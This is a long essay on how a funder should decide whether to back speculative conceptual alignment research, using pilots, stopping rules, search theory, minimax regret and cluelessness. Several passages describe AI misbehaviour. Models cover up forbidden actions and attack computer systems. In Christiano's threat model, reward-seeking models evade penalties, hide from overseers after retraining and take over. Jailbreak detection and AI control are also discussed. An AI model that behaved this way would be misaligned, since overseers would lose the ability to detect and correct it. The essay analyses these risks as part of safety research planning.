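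### How reliable the early sign has to be

The pilot's value depends heavily on the 80 and the 20.

| Promising result if C would succeed | Promising result if C would fail | C's chance after a promising result | Net gain from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 2.10 units |
| 70% | 30% | 29% | 0.65 |
| 60% | 40% | 21% | −0.80 |
| 55% | 45% | 18% | −1.00 |

In the last row, even a promising result leaves C below its break-even probability of 20 percent. The funder would choose testing whatever the pilot showed, so the pilot's whole cost is wasted. In the row above, a promising result would be barely enough to change the decision, and the improvement is worth only 0.2 units. If the pilot is equally accurate for successes and failures, it must be correct about 66 percent of the time to repay its cost.

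False alarms do more harm than missed successes, because C would fail in most cases. The funder loses 0.85 units if the false alarm rate rises by ten percentage points, and 0.6 units if the rate of correct detections falls by the same amount.

In a mature field, a funder could look up how reliable an early sign has been. Drug companies have long records of which medicines passed a small trial and then a large one. Conceptual alignment research has no such records, so the 80 and the 20 are guesses too. Suppose the funder thinks the pilot is equally likely to be the good one in the first row or the useless one in the last. The averages are then 67.5 and 32.5 percent, and the net gain falls from 2.1 units to 0.3. If the chance that the pilot is the good one is below about 42 percent, the funder should not pay for it.

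Research on sparse autoencoders shows how easily early results can mislead. A sparse autoencoder breaks a neural network's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each part will match a concept people can understand. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality data, but that simple methods could do about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says this happened repeatedly. The researchers would get encouraging results, look hard for a strong competing method, and see the advantage disappear, although they had wanted the autoencoders to do better.

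A team that stopped at the encouraging results would have reported a false alarm. If weak comparisons raised the false alarm rate in C's pilot from 20 to 40 percent, the net gain would fall to 0.4 units. Paying someone to build the strongest competing method is therefore one of the better uses of a pilot's budget. This is difficult for C because there is no agreed baseline for a theory of generalization.

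### When waiting for the answer costs too much

A pilot takes time, and the deadline may not move. If the delay reduces C's chance of success by a proportion d, the net gain becomes

6 × (1 − d) − 2.9 − 1,

where 6 is the value of the successes that the pilot identifies, 2.9 is the testing that the funder gives up to back C, and 1 is the cost of the pilot. This reaches zero when d is 35 percent, so even the good pilot loses if the delay costs C more than about a third of its chance.

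Under the log-uniform prior with an upper limit of 3,000 researcher-years, a two-year grant for 100 researcher-years has a 20 percent chance of success. If the deadline is two years away and the funder spends the first year waiting for a pilot, there is time for only half of the work. The chance of success falls to 12 percent, and the pilot is no longer worthwhile. If the deadline is five years away, the grant can start a year late and still run its full length, so the same pilot can be worthwhile. Whether to fund the pilot can therefore depend on when the funder expects the deadline.

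Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, which studied whether Malawi should fund HIV self-testing. On the evidence available, they expected the program to save about 108,000 healthy years of life, after subtracting what the money could have achieved elsewhere. But there was a one in three chance that a study of the program's results would show it to be a mistake. Getting that study's answer immediately would have been worth 41,700 healthy years of life, but the study would take three years.

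| What Malawi could do | Change in healthy years of life |
|---|---|
| Wait three years for the study of results, then decide | −19,900 |
| Start now and run that study alongside | +12,400 |
| Wait one year for a study of costs, then decide | +67,000 |
| Start now and run the cost study alongside | +66,400 |

The cost study had the same one-in-three chance of changing the decision but did much better, partly because it was faster. These figures assume that Malawi could otherwise save one healthy year for every $500. If the figure was instead $138, an estimate for the country's general health spending, neither study had any value, because no plausible result would have made the program a good use of money.

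Starting at once and learning along the way is less attractive for C. Suppose the funder spends $5 million on a full-speed first year, gets a result as reliable as the good pilot's, and moves the other $5 million to testing if the result is bad. This plan avoids delay but is worth 9.55 units, slightly less than the 10 units from testing alone, because half the budget is spent before the result arrives. A small pilot that causes no serious delay is much better than either extreme.

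### Which uncertain option to explore first

A funder who can explore several options has to decide which to explore first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which the searcher will use only the best result. In his example, a company can develop two technologies for making the same product, and the interest rate is 10 percent per period.

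| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value if the company develops only this one | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Value of the best plan that begins with it | 55.9 | 56.3 |

The company should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, faster, safer and better on average, because if omega succeeds, the company can stop without paying for alpha.

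Weitzman's rule gives every option a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and exploring the option. The searcher explores the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best result so far is higher than every remaining reservation price. For an option that costs c and returns R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, the reservation price (ignoring interest) is

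z = R − c / p.

Suppose two teams propose competing projects to develop a theory of generalization, and the funder would use only the better theory. Each project costs 3 units. The safe project has a 60 percent chance of producing a modest theory worth 20 units, and the risky one has a 15 percent chance of producing a full theory worth 50. The safe project has the higher expected net gain, at 9 units compared with 4.5. But its reservation price is only 20 − 3/0.6 = 15, while the risky project's is 50 − 3/0.15 = 30, so the funder should start with the risky project.

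If the funder begins with the safe route, it will always pay for the risky one too, since even a modest theory worth 20 units is below 30. It then expects 11.7 units. If it begins with the risky route, it can skip the safe one after a success, and it expects 12.15. The gain of 0.45 units is the cost of the safe project times the 15 percent chance of not needing it. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains Weitzman's result in the same way: the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box.

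The rule works fairly well with crude estimates. The risky route stays first as long as its chance of success is above 8.6 percent, so the funder's estimate of 15 percent could be too high by a factor of 1.7 without changing the order. If every success is worth the same, the rule is to try the option with the highest chance of success per dollar first, so the funder only needs to rank the options by that ratio.

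Weitzman acknowledged that the rule depends on its assumptions, and several of them fail here. A binding deadline favors safer options. If there is time for only one of the two routes, the funder should take the safe one and expect 9 units. The rule also assumes that one result reveals nothing about the others, but two theories of generalization may fail for the same reason. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should then favor options whose results reveal something about the rest, but found no simple rule for doing so. The rule doesn't cover a choice between C and testing either, because the benefits of both would count.

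Weitzman also required the searcher to open a box before taking what is inside. A funder, however, can back an agenda in full without a pilot, which saves the cost of the pilot but risks funding something worse than expected. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that allowing this option can change both the best order for opening boxes and when to stop.

### Writing a stopping rule

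A pilot helps only if the funder acts on the result, and a funder who has met the team and paid for a year of its work will be tempted to read a mixed result as a good one. It is easier to settle the matter beforehand:

1. Name the choice that the result could change. Woods, Rothery and colleagues (2018), in *Setting Research Priorities in Global Health*, treat this as the essential first step in valuing any study.
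2. Name the sign, including the competing method that the team has to beat.
3. Guess how often the sign would appear if the agenda were going to succeed and if it were going to fail, and check that it would move the estimate across the break-even probability.
4. Set the date.
5. Write down the action for each result, including an unclear or late one.
6. Choose judges who do not depend on the grant.

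For C, the rule might read: "By December 2027, the team will predict how accurately 20 networks, chosen by two outside researchers, handle unfamiliar inputs. If the team's predictions beat those of the best simple statistical method for at least 15 of the networks, we will pay the remaining $9 million. Otherwise, or if the results are late, the money will go to testing."

AI companies already set some research goals in roughly this form. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program. Anthropic had moderate confidence in the goal and warned that research progress may be hard to predict. It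 met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. A funder's stopping rule would also specify what happens to the money if the team misses the target.

That goal was much easier to write than one for C because bug bounties supplied a ready comparison. But some theoretical work does have such tests. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that seeks mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, says in *Returning to ARC* that if its approach fails, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

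A rigid rule can also lead the funder to disregard a valuable finding. C's team might miss its target but discover why every method of that kind fails. The funder can allow for this by letting the team propose a different sign at any time before the results are in. Anyone who wants to change the rule afterward should have to persuade someone who had no part in choosing the grant.

### Why two AI companies changed course

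Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental research on them a lower priority. They had reasoned that a tool that would eventually help with ambitious tasks, such as detecting a deceptive model, should already make something new possible. So they had tested sparse autoencoders against a simpler method on a task that mattered to people outside the field.

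The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen in training. The competing method, a simple classifier called a linear probe that was trained directly on a model's internal activity, was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector built from a single part found by the autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One built from about 20 parts did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples, though the team thought it could probably have found these without them.

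Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. They changed course because other researchers had also found negative results on different tasks, and clear successes were rare. This reasoning is sound because weak evidence adds up. Suppose each negative result is 1.5 times as likely if the tool will never be very useful. One such result lowers a 50 percent chance that the tool will be very useful to 40 percent, and four independent ones lower it to 16 percent. But the actual results were not fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* has five authors, two of whom, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on DeepMind's tests.

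The link between present and eventual usefulness is the weakest part of the argument. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones. They said they might return to the tool if they saw a particularly important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on its core problems. By December 2025 the change had become broader. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends using tasks that researchers can test on today's models as stand-ins for important safety problems.

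Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move for somewhat different reasons. It had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) says the team has shifted over the past year toward research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also begun new work describing how models think at different levels of detail.

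Much of Lindsey's case is that methods for inspecting a model's internal activity have become more urgent. Safety staff often watch for problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so these methods are needed sooner. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

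In the running example's terms, DeepMind's tests lowered its estimate of p, while Anthropic's reasons mostly raise B, the value of the best alternative. If the value of spending the same money on urgent work rose from 10 units to 15, the good pilot's net gain would fall from 2.1 units to 0.15, because both the pilot and the full grant would take money from something more useful. A funder should therefore review its stopping rule when the alternatives change, even if it has learned nothing new about C.

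The two decisions are evidence that experienced researchers can choose between long-term and short-term work on partial information, and can explain the choice in enough detail for others to dispute it. They are not evidence that the earlier work would have failed. Whether it would have may never be known, since both teams have moved their effort elsewhere.

### What a pause can destroy

DeepMind and Anthropic could move researchers to new projects and keep employing them. If a foundation stops paying C's team, its members will look for other jobs while the foundation deliberates, and the team may no longer exist when the results are in. In an immature field, they may be the only people who understand the work. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the team breaks up during the pause, and that even if it stays together, the delay reduces C's chance of success by 20 percent. C's overall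 chance of success then falls by 36 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), just enough to turn the good pilot into a loss.

The funder can avoid most of this by paying salaries until it decides, so that the team can keep working. Six months of salaries for a pilot team of ten people at $100,000 a year each would cost half a unit, well below the pilot's gain of 2.1 units. Scheduling the decision before the pilot money runs out would be better still.

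Staged funding can also change what the team does. If the team needs a result by December, it may drop a hard question for an easier one that will look good by then, as Wentworth's Bob did. Tying money to the sign would then make the sign less reliable. Judges from outside the team can limit this only if they can recognize which questions are hard.

Some research can't be divided into stages or catch up after a late start. Ten researchers may be no faster than three at finding a central idea, and a team that lost a year to a pilot can't always recover it by hiring. *Returning to ARC* predicts that even very competent AI systems will have difficulty dividing up research when little calendar time is left. For work like that, the funder should count a year's delay as a year lost, even if it will have more money or computing power later.

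The people who receive the results may also ignore them. Woods and colleagues list uncertainty about whether a study will inform any decision among the factors that affect its value. For C, the value of the pilot depends heavily on what the funder would do if it ignored the results. If it would pay for testing anyway, it loses only the one unit spent on the pilot, and the pilot is worthwhile as long as there is at least a 32 percent chance that someone acts on the results. If it has become attached to C and would pay for the full agenda regardless, it also loses the 2.5 units by which testing beats C, and the chance has to be at least 63 percent. A funder that has rarely ended a grant after a bad first year should assume that the higher threshold applies.

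### Waiting until research is cheaper

The argument for acting early weakens if AI is about to make research much cheaper. OpenAI planned on this in 2023. Jan Leike, then co-leader of its Superalignment team, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team planned to train an AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then ask it to work out how to align much more capable systems. OpenAI promised the project 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then and set a target of mid-2027. It dissolved the team in less than a year, but others still hope to automate alignment research.

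This case is closer to Arrow and Fisher's than the pilot is, because the way the funder uses its $10 million doesn't affect whether AI becomes cheaper. Under the same log-uniform prior, a tenfold speed-up would raise C's chance from 20 to 71 percent. Waiting for that speed-up would be better than starting now if the theory had more than a 29 percent chance of still arriving in time. If AI sped up only half the work, C's chance would rise only to 30 percent, and the chance of still arriving in time would have to exceed 67 percent for waiting to be better.

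*Returning to ARC* gives reasons to expect the less favorable case. It predicts that when AI is powerful enough to help most, people will be dealing with urgent threats and have little attention to spare. AI systems may still produce conceptual research that looks good without being right, and people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to rely on them. According to the essay, AI will help a great deal, but not enough to make earlier preparation irrelevant. The author has an interest in this conclusion, since they lead ARC, which is hiring for such preparation. But ARC is also hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

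The funder could also delay only part of C. It could pay people now to decide what the theory must explain, since AI is likely to help less with that, and wait to fund the proofs until they are cheaper.

Waiting needs a stopping rule as well, because the argument for it can be repeated every year. Suppose research costs halve each year and there is a 30 percent chance each year that the deadline passes. Ignoring the time the research takes, the funder should wait two years and then spend everything, because in the third year the risk of being too late outweighs the lower price. Waiting those two years raises the chance of a useful theory, as judged today, only from 20 to 23 percent. Waiting two more would lower it to 20 percent again, and every further year would lower it more.

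## Choosing when the estimates disagree or give no guidance

Even after a funder has shrunk its estimates, built a pilot into its plans and set a date for the decision, its advisers may still disagree about C when that date arrives. The funder then needs to know whether their disagreement matters.

### A test for crude estimates

The funder can vary its estimate of C's chance across every value that a reasonable person would defend, and work out the best choice for each. The crude estimate is good enough to decide the matter if the best choice stays the same throughout, but not if it changes.

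The competing priors for C gave chances of success from 8 to 50 percent. Whether that range is too wide depends on how much a success is worth:

| Value of success at C | Break-even probability | Better choice at 8% | Better choice at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | 67% | A | A |
| 50 units | 20% | A | C |
| 200 units | 5% | C | C |

If a success is worth 15 or 200 units, the advisers can stop arguing about the prior. At 50 units, they can't.

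Decision theorists apply the same idea to people whose uncertainty is described by a set of probabilities rather than a single one. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules for such people, all of which reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

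The test can be too strict. If the funder thinks there is a 30 percent chance that C's problem has no solution, the four priors give 8, 13, 16 and 21 percent. C is better only at 21 percent, and only by half a unit, while A is better by 6 units at 8 percent. The choice changes within the range, but a funder who picks A risks very little, so it helps to check how much the wrong choice would lose at each end of the range.

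### Minimax regret

An option's regret is how far its value falls short of the best available option's, given how things really are. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends this rule for planners who have no credible probabilities, because an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is.

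Suppose the funder cannot decide whether C's chance is 5, 15 or 50 percent.

| C's chance | Value of A | Value of C | Regret from funding A | Regret from funding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 15% | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

Funding only A risks a regret of 15 units and funding only C risks 7.5, so the rule selects C. A funder who settled on 15 percent and maximized expected value would choose A.

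The result depends on setting the highest defensible figure for C's chance at 50 percent. If that figure were below 35 percent, A would have the smaller maximum regret. In a choice like this one, minimizing the maximum regret gives the same answer as maximizing expected value with C's chance set at the midpoint of the range, here 27.5 percent. Someone who adopts the rule to avoid estimating C's chance therefore still estimates it when they choose the ends of the range.

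The 50 percent figure also assumes that C's problem can be solved. With the 21 percent ceiling, which allows for the possibility that it may not be, the rule favors A. If the funder named no ceiling, the range would run from 0 to 100 percent, and the funder would have to prefer any agenda with a break-even probability below 50 percent, however hopeless it looked.

Adding an option that the funder will not choose can also reverse the result. Suppose a rival theory would be worth 20 units if C's chance is 5 or 15 percent, and nothing if it is 50 percent. C's maximum regret rises from 7.5 to 17.5 units, because the rival would be worth 17.5 units more than C if C's chance is 5 percent. A's maximum regret stays at 15 and the rival's is 25, so the funder should now choose A, although nothing about A or C has changed.

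A planner can often do better by dividing the money. Manski shows that a health agency that doesn't know which of two treatments is better should give each to part of the population. Applied to the funder, his formula sets C's share at its largest possible advantage over A, divided by the sum of the two largest advantages:

15 / (15 + 7.5) = 2/3.

The regret is then at most 5 units, but only if two-thirds of the money buys two-thirds of C's chance of success. If C needs the full $10 million, the funder could roll a die and fund C on any number from one to four. Its expected regret before the roll is also at most 5 units, but after the roll it has put everything into one agenda and could still miss out on 15 units.

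Manski adds that giving both treatments produces evidence about which is better, so the agency can change the shares for its next group of patients. A funder who makes many small grants of the same kind could do the same, but this wouldn't work for Agenda C because there is only one.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) also found, in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, that when the data leave enough doubt about which treatment is better, infinitely many decision procedures minimize the maximum regret, and all of them sometimes choose at random. The main alternative, maximin, is to pick the option with the best worst case. It favors A, which is worth 10 units, over C, which might be worth only 2.5. But the same paper shows that in a broad class of problems, a maximin decision-maker can do no better than to ignore all data, so a funder using maximin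 in such a problem would have no use for a pilot.

### When success might do harm

The calculations so far assume that a success at C would be good. But a theory of generalization could also help companies build more capable AI models sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. Suppose a success is worth 50 units if it mainly helps safety and −30 if it mainly speeds up capabilities. If h is the chance that it mainly speeds up capabilities, a success is worth 50 − 80h units on average.

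| Chance that a success is harmful | Average value of a success | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 units | 20% |
| 10% | 42 | 24% |
| 25% | 30 | 33% |
| 50% | 10 | 100% |

If h is above 50 percent, testing is better even if C is certain to succeed. If h is above 62.5 percent, a success does more harm than good on average, so a stronger team would make the grant worse. A small risk of harm barely affects the choice, but if advisers disagree about whether h is 10 or 50 percent, that disagreement matters more than the one about C's odds.

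AI control research develops safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) guesses that this work could lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by as much as 2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1. It might raise the chance by speeding up capabilities, making companies complacent, or attracting people who would have reduced the risk more in other ways.

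Even if the work does reduce the chance of an AI takeover, it could be good or bad overall. In one of DiGiovanni's scenarios, the work lowers that chance by two percentage points, and a future run by AI is worth 0.7 on an arbitrary scale. The work is good overall if a future run by benevolent humans is worth 2, but bad if it is worth 0.2. DiGiovanni says that these figures are made up and that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

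A funder whose purpose is to keep people in control of AI still has to consider whether its grants could make a takeover more likely, even if it sets aside the question of which future is better. Grants for testing carry this risk too, since a reassuring result might make a company complacent.

### Consequences that nobody can weigh

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for the inability to tell which of two actions would have better consequences overall. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that it is often harmless. Helping someone across a road delays other people slightly, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. One of those children might become a dictator, but it is just as plausible that not helping would lead to a dictator, so these possibilities cancel out in expected value.

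Greaves finds the cases she calls complex more troubling. Preventing child deaths from malaria, for example, affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this effect is good and that it is bad, with no agreed way to weigh them. These arguments do not mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do, so nobody can assume that they cancel. The same is true of the arguments about whether C would do more for safety or for capabilities.

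Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of one, and considers three standards for what they may do. Take a funder whose set for C runs from 5 to 50 percent:

- An option is acceptable unless another is better under every probability in the set. The funder may then choose either A or C.
- An option is acceptable only if no other is better under any probability in the set. The funder may then choose neither.
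- If the probabilities disagree about which option is best, there is no definite answer about whether either is acceptable. Greaves thinks this comes closest to explaining why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

None of these standards determines which agenda the funder should fund. Greaves also points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make those decisions without being paralyzed. She leaves open whether cluelessness is a deep problem.

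DiGiovanni argues that it is, because people have never thought of many of the possible consequences of their actions. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. The unknown consequences may not cancel out, because discovering a new danger should change our view of what else we may have missed, and it is unclear by how much. People also tend to notice the possibilities that interest them, so the ones they have thought of are a biased sample. DiGiovanni would therefore prefer one action to another only if it is better under every reasonable way of filling in the gaps. This is the funder's sensitivity test applied to all the consequences of a grant, everywhere and forever, and DiGiovanni thinks no choice passes it.

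*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) applies this conclusion only to impartial altruists, who count everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live, and to others with similarly far-reaching aims. These people can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion. DiGiovanni also exempts familiar decisions, where people understand what causes what and have often succeeded before.

A funder who wants a tool that makes AI systems safer within ten years falls somewhere between these cases. It has a little evidence about which research teams tend to deliver, and it doesn't need to compare whole futures. If it wants to do the most good across all time, DiGiovanni's argument applies in full. But the argument would then weaken the case for testing as much as the case for C, so it is no reason to move money from one to the other.

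### Acting on a best guess

Many critics of DiGiovanni reply that a best guess is still the best guide available. One version of this reply is that people have to choose something. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose gives no one a reason to prefer A or C. Another is that people's judgments are at least slightly better than chance, which would be enough to favor one option. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence of this for judgments about total consequences, and that those judgments might reflect people's biases instead.

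In the earlier example of ten conceptual agendas, following worthless estimates does as well on average as picking at random. Estimates with a correlation of 0.1 with true values gain 0.9 units over a random pick, and estimates with a correlation of −0.1 lose the same amount. The case for acting on a best guess therefore depends on thinking it more likely to be a little better than chance than a little worse. That seems reasonable for guesses about whether a team can solve its problem, but it is much less certain for guesses about whether a solution would be good for the world in the long run.

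Feedback can make acting on a guess worthwhile. *The Learning Trap* describes simulations of agents that cannot rank their options. An agent that did nothing whenever it was unsure never acted in 300 runs, so it learned nothing. An equally unsure agent that picked freely did as well as one with precise probabilities. But in single decisions without feedback, best guesses did no better than coin flips. The simulations are stronger evidence against doing nothing by default than against DiGiovanni's argument, since DiGiovanni does not recommend that default. They give the funder a reason to run a pilot of C. The pilot will show whether the team can predict how networks behave, but not whether the finished theory would do more for safety or for capabilities.

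A funder can also track how often new arguments change its mind. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* compares unawareness to chess. A beginner sees a move that wins a pawn and misses the reason it is a blunder. Chess programs estimate how likely further analysis is to change their choice, and stop when a change is unlikely enough. Suppose C's advisers have raised 20 separate considerations and none has reversed the ranking of A and C. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 22, or about 5 percent. If several of the 20 had reversed it, the funder should distrust the current ranking. DiGiovanni's point about biased samples still applies, because advisers who think alike may all miss the same objection.

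In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, awarded several prizes but withheld the largest.

The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even people who hold a set of probabilities can rule out some options. Suppose the funder considers splitting its money equally between A and C, which would cost an extra half unit in administration. If C's chance is p and half the money buys half that chance, the split is worth 4.5 + 25p units. Neither A nor C beats this at every value of p from 5 to 50 percent. But tossing a coin between A and C is worth 5 + 25p on average, half a unit more than the split whatever p is. The funder can therefore reject the split without knowing p. The funder must still choose between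 A and C, and one judge objected that being best under a single probability in the set is very weak support for an option.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences should come in degrees. He proposed scoring them by dividing the distance between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A score of 1 means the ranges just touch. A is preferable with a score of 0.85 if C's chance is between 8 and 21 percent, but C is preferable with a score of 0.33 if its chance is between 5 and 50 percent. The score gives the funder more information than a verdict that the options are incomparable, but it depends as heavily on the ends of the range as minimax regret does.

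### Drawing lots

Some research funders now choose among their best applications at random instead of trying to rank them. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), most of these funders set a minimum standard and give every proposal above it the same chance of funding. Funders that have used this method include the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand.

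The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the United Kingdom, began a trial in 2022 of awarding £10,000 grants by lottery. It wanted a simpler and more transparent process that would take less of its assessors' time and be less open to unconscious bias. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that the winners could become more diverse in ethnicity and institution. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that, after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and rejected applicants were more accepting of the result. The academy has extended the method to a second program. A study of a German funder, listed in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), linked a lottery held before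 peer review to greater representation of women and lower estimated costs.

Fairness and lower assessment costs are good reasons to use lotteries for small grants, but they do not show that lotteries find research with a higher payoff, which is what the funder of C cares about. The saving also matters less for large grants. Spending £1,000 to assess an application for a £10,000 grant costs a tenth of the grant, while spending even $100,000 to assess C would cost only 1 percent of $10 million.

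The ten conceptual agendas illustrate what the funder could lose by using a lottery. Suppose it keeps the five with the highest estimates and draws one at random.

| Method | Average value if estimates have a correlation of 0 with true values | Average value if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all ten | 9.0 units | 9.0 units |
| Draw from the top five | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Take the highest | 9.0 | 11.8 |

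A lottery among the top five loses nothing if the estimates are worthless, and 1.5 units if they are modestly informative. It is a better choice when reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones but can't rank the strong ones, as studies of grant review suggest.

A lottery still requires someone to decide which proposals meet the standard, and it gives each of those an equal chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* points out that a weaker proposal can therefore win while a clearly better one loses. In the earlier ratings of five agendas, E and C were equally important, but E was more tractable. If both met the standard, an equal draw could fund C and reject E. A funder can avoid this by drawing lots only among proposals that it can't tell apart. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a trial in which an institution distributing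 money to improve its research culture held a draw only for the middle group of applications.

If C's chance is 15 percent, drawing lots between A and C with equal odds would be worth 8.75 units, compared with 10 for testing alone. The funder should draw lots only if it has no view about which is better, not just because its advisers disagree.

### Backing people instead of plans

A funder who can't judge a plan can choose a researcher and let them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds biomedical scientists this way, giving them long appointments and tolerating some early failure. In 2011, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso reported that its scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants, and were more likely to move into new lines of research.

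The comparison supports the whole package, so it can't show how much of the difference came from choosing people instead of projects. The institute may also have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do their best work. The comparison also measures high-impact papers, which are not the same as payoffs.

The main advantage for a funder of preparadigmatic work is that a researcher can change direction as soon as the evidence changes, without applying for a new grant. Suppose the funder gives C's lead researcher $10 million to spend on either theory or testing. After spending the first $1 million on C, the researcher learns as much as the good pilot would have shown. The grant is worth 12.4 units if they would abandon C after a bad result and spend the rest on testing, but only 7.5 if they would continue with C regardless. It is therefore worth more than the 10 units from testing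 only if the researcher is at least 51 percent likely to give up their own theory after a bad result.

That is a lot to ask of someone who has spent a career on theory, and they may not run tests as well as A's team. The funder would have to estimate the researcher's judgment and motives instead of C's odds. These may be easier to assess, because a researcher has usually worked on several problems before. The funder can ask former colleagues which ones they abandoned and why. But if the researcher made their name in a mature field, their record may be evidence only that they can solve problems others have already defined.

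## Two alignment agendas whose authors published their odds

A funder who backs a researcher instead of a plan will want to know how well that researcher judges their own work, and two theorists have published odds that help show this. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, returned in 2026 to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and gave odds to explain his decision. Wentworth has written about his plan for alignment every year since 2021, when he rated it more likely than not to work in time. Both do basic theory, as Agenda C's team would, and ARC's aim of predicting how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs is very close to C's.

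### Christiano's case for a backup

AI developers discourage bad behavior by penalizing it in training. Christiano worries that this could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty. If developers caught such a model and retrained it, the retraining would give it a reason to stop them from noticing next time. If the system were very capable and widely used, people might never regain control.

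Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three kinds: shaping how models generalize from their training, preventing malicious behavior, and detecting misalignment. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent. A more capable model could defeat all three at once. It might learn to do whatever training rewards and find ways to take over that people can't block. Meanwhile, the AI assistants people use to spot threats might raise alarms that nobody can tell from false ones. Existing work would then give researchers months or years to find another approach, and Christiano considers ARC the most promising single backup.

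He doesn't expect researchers to learn much from the breakdown itself. In his view, a model that seeks reward by trying to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would try to overthrow a government if it were more capable. So he thinks researchers may as well start looking for a new approach now.

One reader objected that current methods already fail to align today's models, so it makes little sense to say they will break down later. Christiano replied that by "break down" he means that developers can no longer get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over. The reader also argued that no current method has a real chance of aligning much stronger systems. If that is right, the 20 to 30 percent estimate is far too low and the need for a backup is greater.

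Christiano himself raised a more serious objection to ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. A new theory would not help much if companies neglect the methods they already have.

### The agenda and its two bets

ARC wants to find out why a trained network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations, and train the network to improve those predictions. The plan's first bet is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. When physicists or mathematicians find a surprising pattern, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, they nearly always come to understand it well enough for their calculations to match the experiment. Christiano thinks neural networks are very likely no different.

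The second bet is that explaining a pattern is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, finds far more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes the same method can find their explanations. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds.

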